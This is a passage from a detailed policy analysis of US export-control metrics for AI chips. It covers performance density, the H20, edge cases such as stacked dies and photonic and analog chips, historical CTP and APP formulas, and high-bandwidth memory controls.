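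The density test also ranks the L4 above the H20, although the L4 has a lower TPP, much slower memory and no fast links to other GPUs. With the transfer test gone, Nvidia gave the H20 the same link bandwidth as the H100, 900 gigabytes per second. TechPowerUp repeated a Reuters report that the H20 seemed to have faster links than Huawei's competing 910B but less than half its speed at 32-bit arithmetic.

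In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, without changing the published thresholds. Nvidia disclosed the requirement in a securities filing and said it also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect. In July Nvidia said that the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August officials began to issue them. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging purchases, and H20 sales in the quarter to October were only about $50 million.

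The January 2026 licensing rule does not name the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the easier review covers the H200 "as well as less advanced chips", but the rule's conditions suit chips that also sell in the United States. One condition caps a chip's exports at half its American sales. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, so if it has no American sales, the cap allows no exports. The same would be true of the H800. Under this rule, a manufacturer has little reason to design a special version for China. Chinese buyers also have little reason to want an H20 if they can get an H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP.

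### Chips with no countable area

Applicable die area includes only logic dies "manufactured with a process node that uses a non-planar transistor architecture". Non-planar transistors rise above the surface of the silicon. Most chipmakers switched to them from flat, or planar, transistors for logic at around 16 nanometres.

BIS does not explain why only non-planar silicon counts, but the restriction stops designers from lowering a product's performance density by adding cheap planar chips. For example, a chip that scores 4,700 and has 500 square millimetres of non-planar logic has a density of 9.4. If all silicon counted, adding 1,000 square millimetres of planar chips to the package would reduce the density to 3.1 and move the product from the strictest paragraph to the milder one.

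A chip made entirely on a planar process has an applicable area of zero, so its performance density is undefined. Neither the definition nor the FAQ covers this case. For packages that mix planar and non-planar dies, BIS tells exporters to leave out the planar ones.

If a chip has no countable area, an exporter could argue that it has no performance density and so cannot have one of 5.92 or more. An official could reply that density rises without limit as the area shrinks, so the chip belongs in the strictest paragraph. The exporter's reading seems better, because BIS wanted to catch small, efficient chips, and a digital chip made on an old process is usually large and inefficient for its speed.

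That reasoning is weaker for analog and photonic chips, which can reach high scores on old processes. The earlier example of a camera chip with 28 analog arrays scores about 4,700. If its maker used a 40-nanometre planar process and sold the chip for servers, its status would depend on the missing performance density ratio. A 29th array would raise the score above 4,800, where density does not affect the chip's status.

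Photonic chips usually combine an optical die with a digital control die, and only the control die can count as non-planar logic. Take the optical mesh that scores 3,900 at 3 usable bits. With a 100-square-millimetre non-planar control die, its density is 39, twice the H100's. With a planar control die, it has no density at all. The optical die does nearly all the multiplying in both cases, but its area never counts. (An exporter could still argue that the entry requires a digital processing unit to reach the score.)

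The 2023 revision made the rule less definite for these chips. The 2022 entry covered analog units explicitly and did not use area. BIS could make the rule definite again by telling exporters to use total die area when a chip has no non-planar logic. A 600-square-millimetre version of the 28-array chip would then have a density of 7.8 and fall under 3A090.a. If BIS preferred to exempt such chips, it could set their density to zero. The exemption would be harmless for old digital designs, but it would also cover any analog chip scoring below 4,800 that proved useful for large models.

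### Stacks and wafers

Some designers stack dies to shorten the connections between them. Under the FAQ, exporters count the area of every level of stacked logic, so stacking does not raise density. Two stacked dies, each with an area of 400 square millimetres and a score of 1,200, have a total score of 2,400 and a density of 3.0, which puts them in 3A090.b. If BIS counted only the footprint, the density would be 6.0 and 3A090.a would apply.

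Memory in a stack is harder to classify. HBM does not count toward die area because BIS considers it memory rather than logic, but SRAM on a logic die does count. The FAQ does not specify whether to count a separate die that holds only SRAM. Suppose a 500-square-millimetre processor scores 2,300 and sits on a 300-square-millimetre SRAM die made with non-planar transistors. Its density is 4.6 without the SRAM die and 2.9 with it, so the entry covers the processor only if the SRAM die is excluded. This question could arise for more designs as engineers move memory closer to the arithmetic units.

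The performance density test makes no difference to a wafer-scale processor, because any useful one is large enough to exceed the total processing performance threshold of 4,800. Cerebras's wafer, at 46,225 square millimetres, reaches that threshold with a density of only about 0.1. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, note that the 2023 revision brought Cerebras's wafers under control, as expected once the transfer test was removed.

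Cerebras's wafer could fall under a milder rule if it were cut into pieces. At the low estimate of 200,000 for its dense TPP, the wafer has a performance density of 4.3 and falls under 3A090.a. If Cerebras cut it into 84 chips, each would have a TPP of about 2,400 and fall under 3A090.b instead. But the chips would lose the fast connections that make the wafer valuable, so the stricter treatment of the whole wafer is reasonable in this case.

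### The argument of *Whack-a-Chip*

Gupta and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published their paper in November 2024, when the H20 could still be exported freely. They argue that controls based on hardware thresholds fail because better software makes weaker chips sufficient. They also predict that manufacturers will respond to each new limit with a chip slightly below it.

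Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Tencent released that month. Tencent's documentation says that it trained the model on H20s. The researchers also examined the training code, which uses an Nvidia communication library, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's GPUs have supported only since the A100's generation, and a way of moving data directly between GPUs that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. These features narrow the hardware to a few modern data-centre GPUs but don't identify the H20 specifically, so the claim that Tencent used H20s depends on its own statement.

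According to the paper, Tencent was helped to use the chips efficiently by the mixture-of-experts design, 16-bit arithmetic, and a software library that divides the weights, corrections and other training data among the GPUs. The H20's large memory also helped.

The example shows that H20s can train a strong model, but Gupta and colleagues overstate the chip's power when they credit it with three-quarters of the H100's performance. At 16 bits, the main format for training, the H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second, 15% of the H100's 989 trillion. Hunyuan-Large has 52 billion active parameters and was trained on about 7 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. At 40% utilisation, that training would take about 43 days on 10,000 H20s and about 6 days on 10,000 H100s. A run of 10^26 operations would take more than six months on 100,000 H20s, compared with 29 days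 on the same number of H100s.

The 2023 thresholds therefore held back training much more than the transfer test had. The H800 kept all of the H100's arithmetic speed, while the H20 lost 85% of it. Nvidia did produce a chip just below each set of limits, which fits the whack-a-mole argument, but the H20 was far worse for training than the H800.

The researchers suggest that, instead of using the thresholds, the government identify harmful uses of AI, maintain benchmarks for them, and train models on restricted hardware to estimate what Chinese developers can achieve. This would help officials judge whether a limit is working, but exporters would still need some measure of hardware to know which chips require a licence.

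BIS had already argued for simple parameters in its replies to comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could understand the rule, and others could not tell how to calculate the score. BIS considered writing a practical guide but decided to simplify the text instead. It also promised to review the controls regularly, including numerical parameters that might need re-evaluation. With simple parameters, exporters can classify their own products and officials can check the result. The drawback is that designers also know exactly how close a product may come to the limit.

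Density is harder to work out than TPP because data sheets often omit the die area. An exporter who notifies BIS of a shipment instead of applying for a licence may not know the density. In that case, the exporter can authorise BIS to ask the manufacturer, though BIS expects to have the figure already in most cases.

Revising the parameters also takes time. Nvidia sold the A800 for about a year before BIS closed the gap, and the H20 for more than a year before the government required a licence. DeepSeek's V3, released a month after *Whack-a-Chip*, showed how much a developer could do with chips bought in such an interval. Better software reduced the effect of the controls but did not remove it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in an interview earlier that year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

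### Interconnect bandwidth in the 2026 rule

The January 2026 rule brings back interconnect bandwidth, this time as a figure to report. An exporter who wants the easier review must declare it for each product, and an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips do not exceed the declared figure. BIS sets limits only on TPP and memory bandwidth, so a chip's interconnect bandwidth does not disqualify it by itself.

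BIS does not say why it wants the figure. The figure could help officials spot altered products, because the exporter must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. It would also give BIS data for setting a limit later.

The definition resembles the 2022 test but excludes connections to other chips in the same package. Links to memory must count as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so exporters cannot leave them out. The declared figure for an H200 would be about 1,030 gigabytes per second, made up of 900 for its links to other GPUs and 128 for its connection to the host computer.

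The declared figure for a Cerebras CS-2 would be about 300 if its ports are the wafer's only external connections. Machines of the CS-2's generation need much less traffic between processors, but this figure alone would make the CS-2 seem less suited than the H200 to training large models. If BIS turns the declared figure into a limit, it will have to decide how to treat a chip that needs few links because it contains so much of the cluster.

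## Earlier performance metrics and entries for unconventional computers

The United States has scored computers for export control since about the early 1970s, long before AI chips, and it used three other formulas before TPP. Each gave odd results once engineers built machines that its designers had not anticipated. The control list also has an entry that covers certain unusual computers by type, without a formula.

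### Composite theoretical performance

The oldest of the three formulas, the processing data rate, measured how many bits a processor could handle per second. *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (Lawrence, 1989), a report for the Commerce Department, showed how badly the formula fitted parallel computers. If processors shared a memory, officials added the fastest processor's full rate to 75% of the rate of each of the others. If each processor had its own memory, officials rated them separately.

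Lawrence compared two machines built from the same processor, rated at 88 million bits per second. One had 16 processors with separate memories, so its rating stayed at 88, within the limit of 100 that then applied to exports to China. The other had only two processors, but they shared a memory, so its rating was 88 + 66 = 154, which exceeded the limit. Lawrence also found that part of the definition made no sense for machines in which one control unit sends the same instruction to many arithmetic units, which is roughly how a GPU works.

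By 1992 the government had adopted composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The 2001 edition of the control list, *Category 4*, sets out the calculation. It starts with the number of operations each arithmetic unit can perform per second and multiplies that by a weight for bit length:

weight = 1/3 + bit length ÷ 96

A 64-bit operation counts in full and a 16-bit operation counts as half. The formula adds up the units at a discount because processors working together lose time to communication. For processors with separate memories, the discount grows with their number, and each one after the 256th adds at most 30% of its own score. Links slower than 20 megabytes per second can reduce the total further. A machine with 1,000 identical processors and fast links scores about 353 times as much as one processor.

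CTP handled some unusual hardware better than TPP does. It had fallback rules, based on a processor's fastest operation, for processors that could neither add nor multiply. A chip that only adds is hard to score under TPP but would have had a definite CTP score, because the CTP formula counted integer additions at a third of their rate.

The thresholds, however, had to be raised repeatedly. In 1992 the government required a licence for computers above 195 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration (1994), as BIS was then called, raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), the licensing threshold for countries such as China and Russia had reached 190,000 MTOPS by 2002, nearly a thousand times the 1992 figure. The last increase reportedly followed the launch of Intel's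 Itanium processor and would have let manufacturers sell a popular 32-processor server without a licence. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop scored 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 threshold.

Raising the thresholds did not fix the CTP formula, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) gave two main reasons for replacing it. First, CTP did not properly distinguish systems built from cheap, widely available processors from special-order vector computers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers and were more valuable for military research. Second, it counted operations on short numbers. Ordinary processors had gained circuits for these operations to handle sound and video, and the circuits could double a processor's score without making it any better at scientific work.

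### Adjusted peak performance

The replacement came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. They agreed in December 2005 to use adjusted peak performance (APP):

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is how many trillion floating-point additions and multiplications a processor can perform per second on numbers of at least 64 bits. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

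The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based the weights on a standard benchmark and on how the two kinds of machine performed in a range of applications. It called the 0.3 weight for ordinary processors a rough approximation. Under the original limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT), a vector computer needed a licence at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, while a cluster of ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion before needing one. Few exporters still needed licences for such machines. BIS expected the change to cut applications by about 90%, or about six over the next six months.

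The limit has since risen to 70 WT. An H100 performs up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Its instructions work on groups of 32 numbers, and the definition of a vector processor requires registers that hold at least 64, so the lower weight applies:

APP = 0.3 × 67 = 20.1 WT

Processors are scored together if they share memory through hardware. If the eight GPUs in a typical server qualify, the server scores about 161 WT and exceeds the limit. AMD's data-centre GPUs work on groups of 64 numbers and could arguably count as vector processors, which get a higher weight. The MI325X performs about 163 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 49 WT with the lower weight or 147 WT with the vector weight.

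The H100 has a high APP only because Nvidia also designed it for scientific work. The newer B300 is more than twice as fast as the H100 at 16 bits but has few 64-bit circuits, so its APP is only about 0.4 WT. A server with eight B300s scores about 3 WT, and a rack of 72 scores less than 30. Processors that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic, such as NorthPole and Cerebras's wafer, have an APP of zero.

The table shows how much one floating-point operation counts in each formula, relative to a 64-bit operation.

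| Bit length | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 67% | 0% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 8 | 42% | 0% | 13% |

Ignoring short numbers was reasonable in 2006, when the main concern was scientific simulation. Neural networks later made operations on short numbers the most important ones. The A100 scores only about 6 WT on APP, although it was the standard chip for training large models in 2022. With that year's rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to restrict chips that China could use to train AI models for military purposes. The rule also mentions high-end supercomputing, for which APP was still useful, so BIS added the new chip score to the control list and kept APP.

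BIS has also used memory and interconnect bandwidth, two measures it had previously rejected. In its 2006 rule, BIS wrote that it had turned down proposals to include them because they were hard to define or required manufacturers to reveal more confidential data.

### How long a metric lasts

| Measure | Period of use | Main reason it stopped fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Processing data rate | About 1970 to 1992 at the latest | Parallel computers |
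| CTP | 1992 or earlier to 2006 | Clusters of ordinary processors |
| APP | Since 2006 | AI chips that use short numbers |
| Chip score with transfer rate | October 2022 to November 2023 | Chips with slower links |
| Chip score with performance density | Since November 2023 | Still in use |

General formulas have lasted about 15 to 20 years but stopped being useful sooner. A 1995 Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls, but CTP stayed in use for another decade.

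Legislation was one reason the MTOPS controls were slow to change. Congress wrote MTOPS figures into a 1998 defence law, and the president then had to report to Congress and wait, initially for six months, before raising them. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that President Clinton supported ending the computer controls in January 2001, citing the lack of a meaningful standard, but kept them because the law required it.

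Judging by the earlier metrics, a formula for computing power probably fits the hardware well for 4 to 14 years. The lower figure comes from the Stanford study of CTP, and the upper one from APP, which the A100 outgrew 14 years after APP was adopted. Two cases are weak evidence, and the 2022 test failed much sooner because Nvidia could avoid it by changing one feature that mattered little to its customers. TPP's basic calculation is now four years old and can't be avoided so easily, but the move to 4-bit training and the arrival of analog chips would both strain it.

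### Computers controlled by type

Entry 4A004 covers systolic array computers, neural computers and optical computers, with no minimum speed. Exporters need a licence to send them to China and many other countries for national-security reasons. An exception for shipments worth up to $5,000 does not extend to China. The entry comes from the Wassenaar list, and European countries use almost the same wording. The 2001 US list already had the same three types, so the entry predates any machine it might now cover.

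The current control list of the Bureau of Industry and Security defines all three, but the definitions do not always match current engineering usage. The entry for systolic array computers covers only those whose data flow is "dynamically controllable at the logic gate level by the user". This fits computers built from field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Engineers use "systolic array" for a grid of multipliers that pass data to their neighbours, and Google's tensor processing units contain such grids. The entry does not cover Google's chips because users can program them but cannot rearrange their logic gates.

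Neural computers are devices "designed or modified to mimic the behavior of a neuron" or a group of neurons. The definition also says that these devices can adjust "the weights and numbers of the interconnections" in hardware, based on earlier data, so it covers only neuromorphic chips that can learn. Intel's Loihi 2 can change its weights as it runs, so Hala Point, which is built from these chips, probably qualifies. An exporter could object that the hardware must also change the number of connections. An official could reply that setting a weight to zero removes a connection in practice.

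NorthPole does not qualify, although the brain inspired its design, because it only runs networks trained elsewhere. The same is true of most analog memory arrays and of spiking chips with fixed weights. GPUs adjust weights during training, but only in software, using general-purpose circuits.

The definition of an optical computer requires it to use light to represent data and to have logic elements "based on directly coupled optical devices". This seems to describe a computer with optical logic gates, which nobody sells. Light passes directly from one device to the next in a mesh of interferometers, so an official could argue that the mesh qualifies. The manufacturer could answer that the mesh only multiplies and that the chip's logic is electronic. Lightmatter's Passage M1000 falls outside the definition because it carries data as light but does not calculate with it.

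In 2001 a separate entry, 4A002, covered hybrid computers, which combine analog and digital processing, if they had at least 32 channels of analog-to-digital conversion, a resolution of 14 bits plus a sign bit, and a rate of 200,000 conversions per second. These figures now appear only in a less restrictive entry, 4A994. An analog AI chip with 8-bit converters would fall short of the resolution threshold, however fast it was. Still, the entry is a precedent for basing an analog chip's bit length on its converters.

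### Whether unconventional machines escape

Kashif and colleagues include export controls among the rules that rely on limits on computing power, and conclude that neuromorphic hardware "slips through AI regulations". This is too broad for American export controls, because a neuromorphic computer that learns in hardware probably needs a licence for export to China under entry 4A004, even if its chips have a TPP of only 5.

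The note that extends entry 4A090 to analog and hybrid computers adds little protection, because at least one chip inside must still reach the limits in 3A090. An analog computer with 100 chips scoring 4,700 each could have a total of 470,000, about as much as 30 H100s, and still fall outside 4A090 if the manufacturer had not designed or marketed the chips for data centres. Adding a single H100 would bring the computer under the entry.

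Since 2023, a separate paragraph of 4A004 has applied the stricter AI controls to any neural, optical or systolic computer that also meets the limits in 4A090. The table combines the entries.

| Machine | Covered by type (4A004) | Covered by score (3A090 or 4A090) |
|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | Probably | No |
| Spiking chip that cannot learn | Probably not | Not at present speeds |
| NorthPole | No | No |
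| Analog array for running models | Probably not | Unclear above the thresholds |
| Photonic processor | Arguable | Unclear above the thresholds; Lightmatter's is below them |
| Probabilistic chip | Probably not | No agreed way to score it |
| Cerebras wafer | No | Yes |

Export controls therefore cover neuromorphic and photonic hardware unevenly. The clearest gap is for analog and photonic chips that run models without learning in hardware. This gap matters little for frontier AI at present because no such chip can train a large model. It would matter more if a manufacturer solved the noise and memory problems, since both the 3A090 score and the optical definition would then be open to dispute.

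The November 2026 rule on remote access does not use 4A004. A Chinese company might need a licence to import a neuromorphic computer, but that rule would not require one for renting time on the same machine in another country.

### Type compared with number

When controls list computers by type, exporters and officials do not have to calculate performance, and manufacturers cannot avoid the controls by slowing a link or switching off some circuits. But this approach treats a billion-neuron system the same as a laboratory board that recognises handwritten digits. A university may need a licence to send such a board to a partner in China, even though a company can freely export a gaming card that could do the same task far faster. The definitions also depend on what the designers were imitating, which has little to do with what the machine can do.

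A numerical limit exempts weak machines, provided the metric reflects the capability the government is concerned about. Otherwise, very powerful machines can score low or even zero, as the B300 and Cerebras's wafer do under APP.

The entry for quantum computers, 4A906, combines the two methods. It names the type of machine and uses measurements suited to it: the number of working qubits and the error rate of a basic two-qubit operation. A computer with 34 to 99 qubits is covered only if that error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The permitted error rate rises in steps with the number of qubits, and computers with 2,000 or more are covered at any error rate. This exempts small, unreliable machines without requiring anyone to convert qubits into floating-point operations.

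A similar entry for neural computers would first need an agreed measure of performance, since manufacturers still report different ones, from neuron counts to joules per task. However good the measure, the entry would also have to specify which machines it covers. Entry 4A906, for example, excludes quantum annealers, which solve certain optimisation problems by settling into a low-energy state, so it doesn't cover an annealer even with 5,000 qubits.

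## High-bandwidth memory controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected memory bandwidth as a measure in 2006 but now uses it in two rules. A December 2024 rule restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold by itself. The January 2026 licensing rule caps the memory bandwidth of chips that qualify for easier review. Both rules suit GPUs, whose fast memory comes in stacks of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the cheap, dense memory that ordinary computers also use as main memory.

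### Why memory limits the speed of text

A chip writing for one user has to read every weight that each token uses, so its memory sets a ceiling on its speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights fills 70 gigabytes, all of which the chip must read to generate each token. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can generate at most 3,350 ÷ 70, or about 48, tokens per second. Reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds per token, while the 140 billion operations take only 0.07 milliseconds. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would be hardly any faster.

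| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Most tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 57 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 48 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | 69 |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | 86 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 114 |

The H20 beats the H100 at this task with 15% of its total processing performance (TPP).

When a chip serves many users at once, each reading of the weights produces one token per user, but each user also needs a separate key-value cache. For Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the cache for an 8,000-token conversation takes about 2.6 gigabytes at 16 bits. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and 26 such users. Serving all 26, it could generate about 900 tokens per second in total, with its arithmetic circuits still idle more than 90% of the time. An H100 has the same TPP but only 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for the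 weights and three users.

Mixture-of-experts models need less memory bandwidth to serve one user but more memory capacity. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek's V3 reads about 37 gigabytes per token but takes up 671 gigabytes of memory.

### The control on memory stacks

Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* describes an HBM stack as several DRAM dies on top of a base die that handles communication. Very fine connections join the stack to a processor beside it, usually through a slice of silicon underneath both. According to LaPedus, in *AMD, Qualcomm Debut New Packaging Technologies*, the main suppliers are Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix. Micron is American and the other two are South Korean, which makes HBM convenient to control.

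In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that a fast processor is wasted without equally fast memory, and that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM. It added a paragraph, 3A090.c, which covers HBM "having a 'memory bandwidth density' greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter". The calculation is:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the package or stack in square millimetres

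BIS chose density over plain bandwidth so that a manufacturer could not escape by selling a larger number of smaller stacks. The paragraph also covers DRAM that does not follow the industry's HBM standards, provided it exceeds the same density. These are approximate results for three kinds of memory:

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 chip, for graphics cards | 128 | 168 | 0.8 | Not covered |
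| HBM2 stack, introduced in 2016 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Covered, but may qualify for an exception |
| HBM3 stack, as in the H100's generation | 819 | 110 | 7.4 | Covered |

The threshold falls in a wide gap between ordinary memory and HBM. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it.

Under the definition, if a stack comes in a package, the exporter divides the bandwidth by the area of the package. An HBM3 stack sealed in a package larger than 410 square millimetres, about 20 mm by 20 mm, would therefore have a density below 2. BIS would no doubt regard using a large package to lower the density as evasion, but it could prevent this by always using the area of the stack.

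Exporters need a licence to send high-bandwidth memory to Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to supply companies from those places that operate elsewhere. The rule also covers stacks made abroad with American technology. Officials presume they will refuse a licence unless the customer is a foreign company operating in one of those places, in which case they presume they will approve it.

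The Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted all of entry 3A090 in February 2025 to correct a different paragraph, and kept the same threshold for HBM. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on remote access excludes stand-alone HBM from its new control on data centres. This makes sense because customers rent whole computers rather than separate memory.

### The exception for packaging

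Many chips from American and allied companies are packaged at factories in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets these companies send memory to those factories without a licence if its density is below 3.3. HBM2 qualifies by the figures above, but HBM3 does not.

The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging site, with no distributor in between. The finished chip generally has to stay below the limits in 3A090. If an American or allied company runs the site, it confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the chips to the designer. Any other site must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who counts the memory stacks inside them.

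A difference of more than 1% between the number of stacks shipped and the number returned is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping more. For example, if 10,000 stacks went out and 9,850 came back, the exporter would have to stop shipping until it resolved the discrepancy. An exporter who cannot explain the loss must report it to BIS within 60 days. The exception does not allow packaging at a facility in China that also produces advanced chips.

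### Memory inside a finished chip

Paragraph 3A090.c does not cover HBM once it is packaged with a logic chip whose "dominant function" is processing. Officials then classify the product as a processor, based on its TPP and performance density. HBM attached to a logic die that only controls the connection still counts as memory.

BIS gives no test for the dominant function. This matters because the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that HBM was reaching China in packages with a cheap 16-nanometre logic die, reportedly soldered weakly enough for buyers to remove the memory. Formally, such a package contains a processor with a low score. BIS could reasonably argue that a processor nobody intends to use cannot be the dominant function, but a numerical test, such as a minimum TPP for each gigabyte per second of memory bandwidth, would settle the matter in advance.

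A genuine product could use the same gap. A chip with eight HBM3 stacks and a TPP of 1,500, just below the lowest threshold in 3A090, would have a memory bandwidth of about 6,550 gigabytes per second. It could generate 94 tokens per second with the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 69 on an H200, and would have enough computing power to do so for about a dozen users at once. If processing is its dominant function, neither the memory paragraph nor the processor paragraphs cover it. The chip would be poor at training, but BIS has stated that it is also concerned about running advanced models.

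The US government has dealt with this problem case by case, as when it required a licence for the H20 and for chips with the same memory bandwidth.

### Total DRAM bandwidth

The January 2026 rule was the first published rule to set a limit on a processor's memory bandwidth. To qualify for the easier review, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That limit is about 8% above the MI325X's bandwidth and well below the B200's.

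The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the quantity as the combined bandwidth between the chip and all its DRAM, inside or outside the package. It names HBM and GDDR, the memory on graphics cards, as examples. Bandwidth to DRAM that the chip reaches over a network or a link to other chips may count as interconnect bandwidth instead. This definition is broader than 3A090.c because it doesn't depend on the DRAM's type or area.

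The limit only distinguishes among chips that already need a licence, so it would not affect the hypothetical chip with a TPP of 1,500, even though that chip's bandwidth is slightly over 6,500. The rule also does not limit memory capacity. Applicants must declare how much DRAM is in the package, and a laboratory checks the figure, but a chip with 141 gigabytes is subject to the same limits as one with 500.

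The rule also works against the control on standalone memory. Each H200 contains six stacks of HBM3E, a faster successor to HBM3. If officials approved 50,000 H200s for China, the shipment would include 300,000 stacks that the same customers could not buy separately. The stacks would be difficult to reuse, but Chinese companies would need less HBM of their own if they could buy finished processors that contained it.

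### Chips that keep their data in SRAM

Both measures assume that fast memory is DRAM. Paragraph 3A090.c also assumes that the memory is a separate product that one company can sell and another can place beside a processor. SRAM on the processor itself is neither DRAM nor a separate product.

The Groq 3 LPU reads its SRAM at 150,000 gigabytes per second, 23 times the January 2026 limit. That bandwidth doesn't count towards the limit, which covers only DRAM. The chip's TPP of 9,600 puts it under the strictest processor paragraph, so it needs a licence for China, but it meets both numerical conditions for easier review. It might still not qualify, because Nvidia launched it after the rule came out. The memory limit would not be the obstacle, even though the chip is designed to generate text quickly.

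Cerebras's wafer, with 21 million gigabytes per second of SRAM bandwidth, likewise falls outside the memory measures. Its TPP is too high for the easier review in any case. The external memory it uses in training connects through a network, so that memory's bandwidth belongs under interconnect.

SRAM is faster than HBM but holds far less data in the same area. The Cerebras wafer holds just under 1 megabyte per square millimetre, including the space for its cores, while a 16-gigabyte HBM3 stack holds about 145 megabytes per square millimetre of the area it covers. The 70-billion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits per parameter, fits on one H100 but needs 140 Groq 3 LPUs. A country that lacked HBM could replace it with SRAM only by using a much larger quantity of advanced logic silicon, which export controls also restrict.

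### DRAM bonded to the processor

Engineers can also bond DRAM directly on top of a processor, or put the processor underneath a memory stack. Connections can then run vertically across the whole surface instead of along the edge. A DRAM die of 100 square millimetres with 10,000 data connections, each carrying a billion bits per second, would have a bandwidth of 1,250 gigabytes per second. Its bandwidth density would be 12.5 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, higher than an HBM3 stack's, without any fast signalling.

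The classification depends on when the product crosses a border. Before bonding, an official could classify the DRAM die as HBM, since memory can count as HBM without following the industry's standards. The exporter could object that a bare die is neither a package nor a stack, and that it has no usable bandwidth until it is attached to something. After bonding, the product is a processor, and its classification depends only on its TPP and performance density. Its DRAM should still count towards the January 2026 limit. An exporter might argue that the bonded layers form one integrated circuit, so there is no bandwidth "between" the chip and its memory. But a similar argument could be made for the H200, whose memory BIS plainly means to count.

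Heat is the main technical difficulty. DRAM cells lose their charge faster when they are hot, so designers have to limit the power of the processor directly below them. The other difficulty is yield. If 90% of logic dies and 90% of DRAM dies work, and the factory bonds whole wafers without matching good dies, 81% of the pairs work. With four layers of DRAM, 59% of the stacks work.

### Memory that calculates

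For SK Hynix's memory chip with built-in processors, the result of the density test depends on where one measures bandwidth. The chip, a form of GDDR6, exchanges about 64 gigabytes per second with the outside. Dividing that by its package area of about 168 square millimetres gives a density of 0.4, far below the threshold. But the chip performs about 10^12 operations per second on 16-bit weights. Each weight is two bytes and is used in two operations, so the internal processors must read about 1,000 gigabytes per second. That internal bandwidth gives a density of about 6.

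Memory bandwidth ordinarily means the external rate, so the memory paragraph probably doesn't cover the chip. As a processor, it has a TPP of only 16. The gap is small for now because one chip holds only about a gigabyte. But a system with hundreds of these chips could run a large model at a speed that neither the memory paragraph nor the processor paragraphs would account for.

Analog compute-in-memory falls further outside the controls. It stores its weights in flash or other non-DRAM cells, so it has no memory bandwidth under either rule. Whether it counts as a processor depends on the unsettled questions about bit length and digital units. Its designers give up precision and the ability to load a new model quickly.

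### Ordinary graphics and mobile memory

The most conventional way to avoid HBM is to use slower memory. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card, has 96 gigabytes of GDDR7 with a bandwidth of about 1,800 gigabytes per second, which limits it to 26 tokens per second with the 70-billion-parameter model. 3A090.c does not cover the memory chips, but the processor's TPP of about 8,000 still brings the card under the 3A090 entry. In 2025, Qualcomm announced a data-centre card with 768 gigabytes of LPDDR, the memory used in mobile phones, which favours capacity over speed.

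Conventional memory is much cheaper than HBM. SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall* puts the cost of HBM at three or more times that of standard DDR5 per gigabyte. But matching HBM's speed takes many conventional chips. A processor would need 51 GDDR7 chips, at 128 gigabytes per second each, to reach 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it has limited space along its edges to connect them.

Ordinary memory is also improving. SemiAnalysis' *ISSCC 2026* (2026) reports on new GDDR7 from SK Hynix and new LPDDR6 from SK Hynix and Samsung, presented at a chip-design conference. A GDDR chip in the same package would cross the density threshold at 336 gigabytes per second, 2.6 times the figure in the table. If memory makers reach that bandwidth, 3A090.c could start to cover parts for gaming cards, and BIS would have to raise the threshold.

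| Design | Covered as memory | Covered as a processor | Counts as DRAM bandwidth | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM on the chip (Groq, Cerebras) | No | Yes | No | Very little capacity |
| DRAM bonded to logic | Perhaps, before bonding | Depends on its score | Yes | Heat and yield |
| Processors inside DRAM | Depends on which bandwidth counts | No, at present speeds | Only the external part | Less room for data |
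| Analog memory arrays | No | Unclear | No | Precision; slow rewriting |
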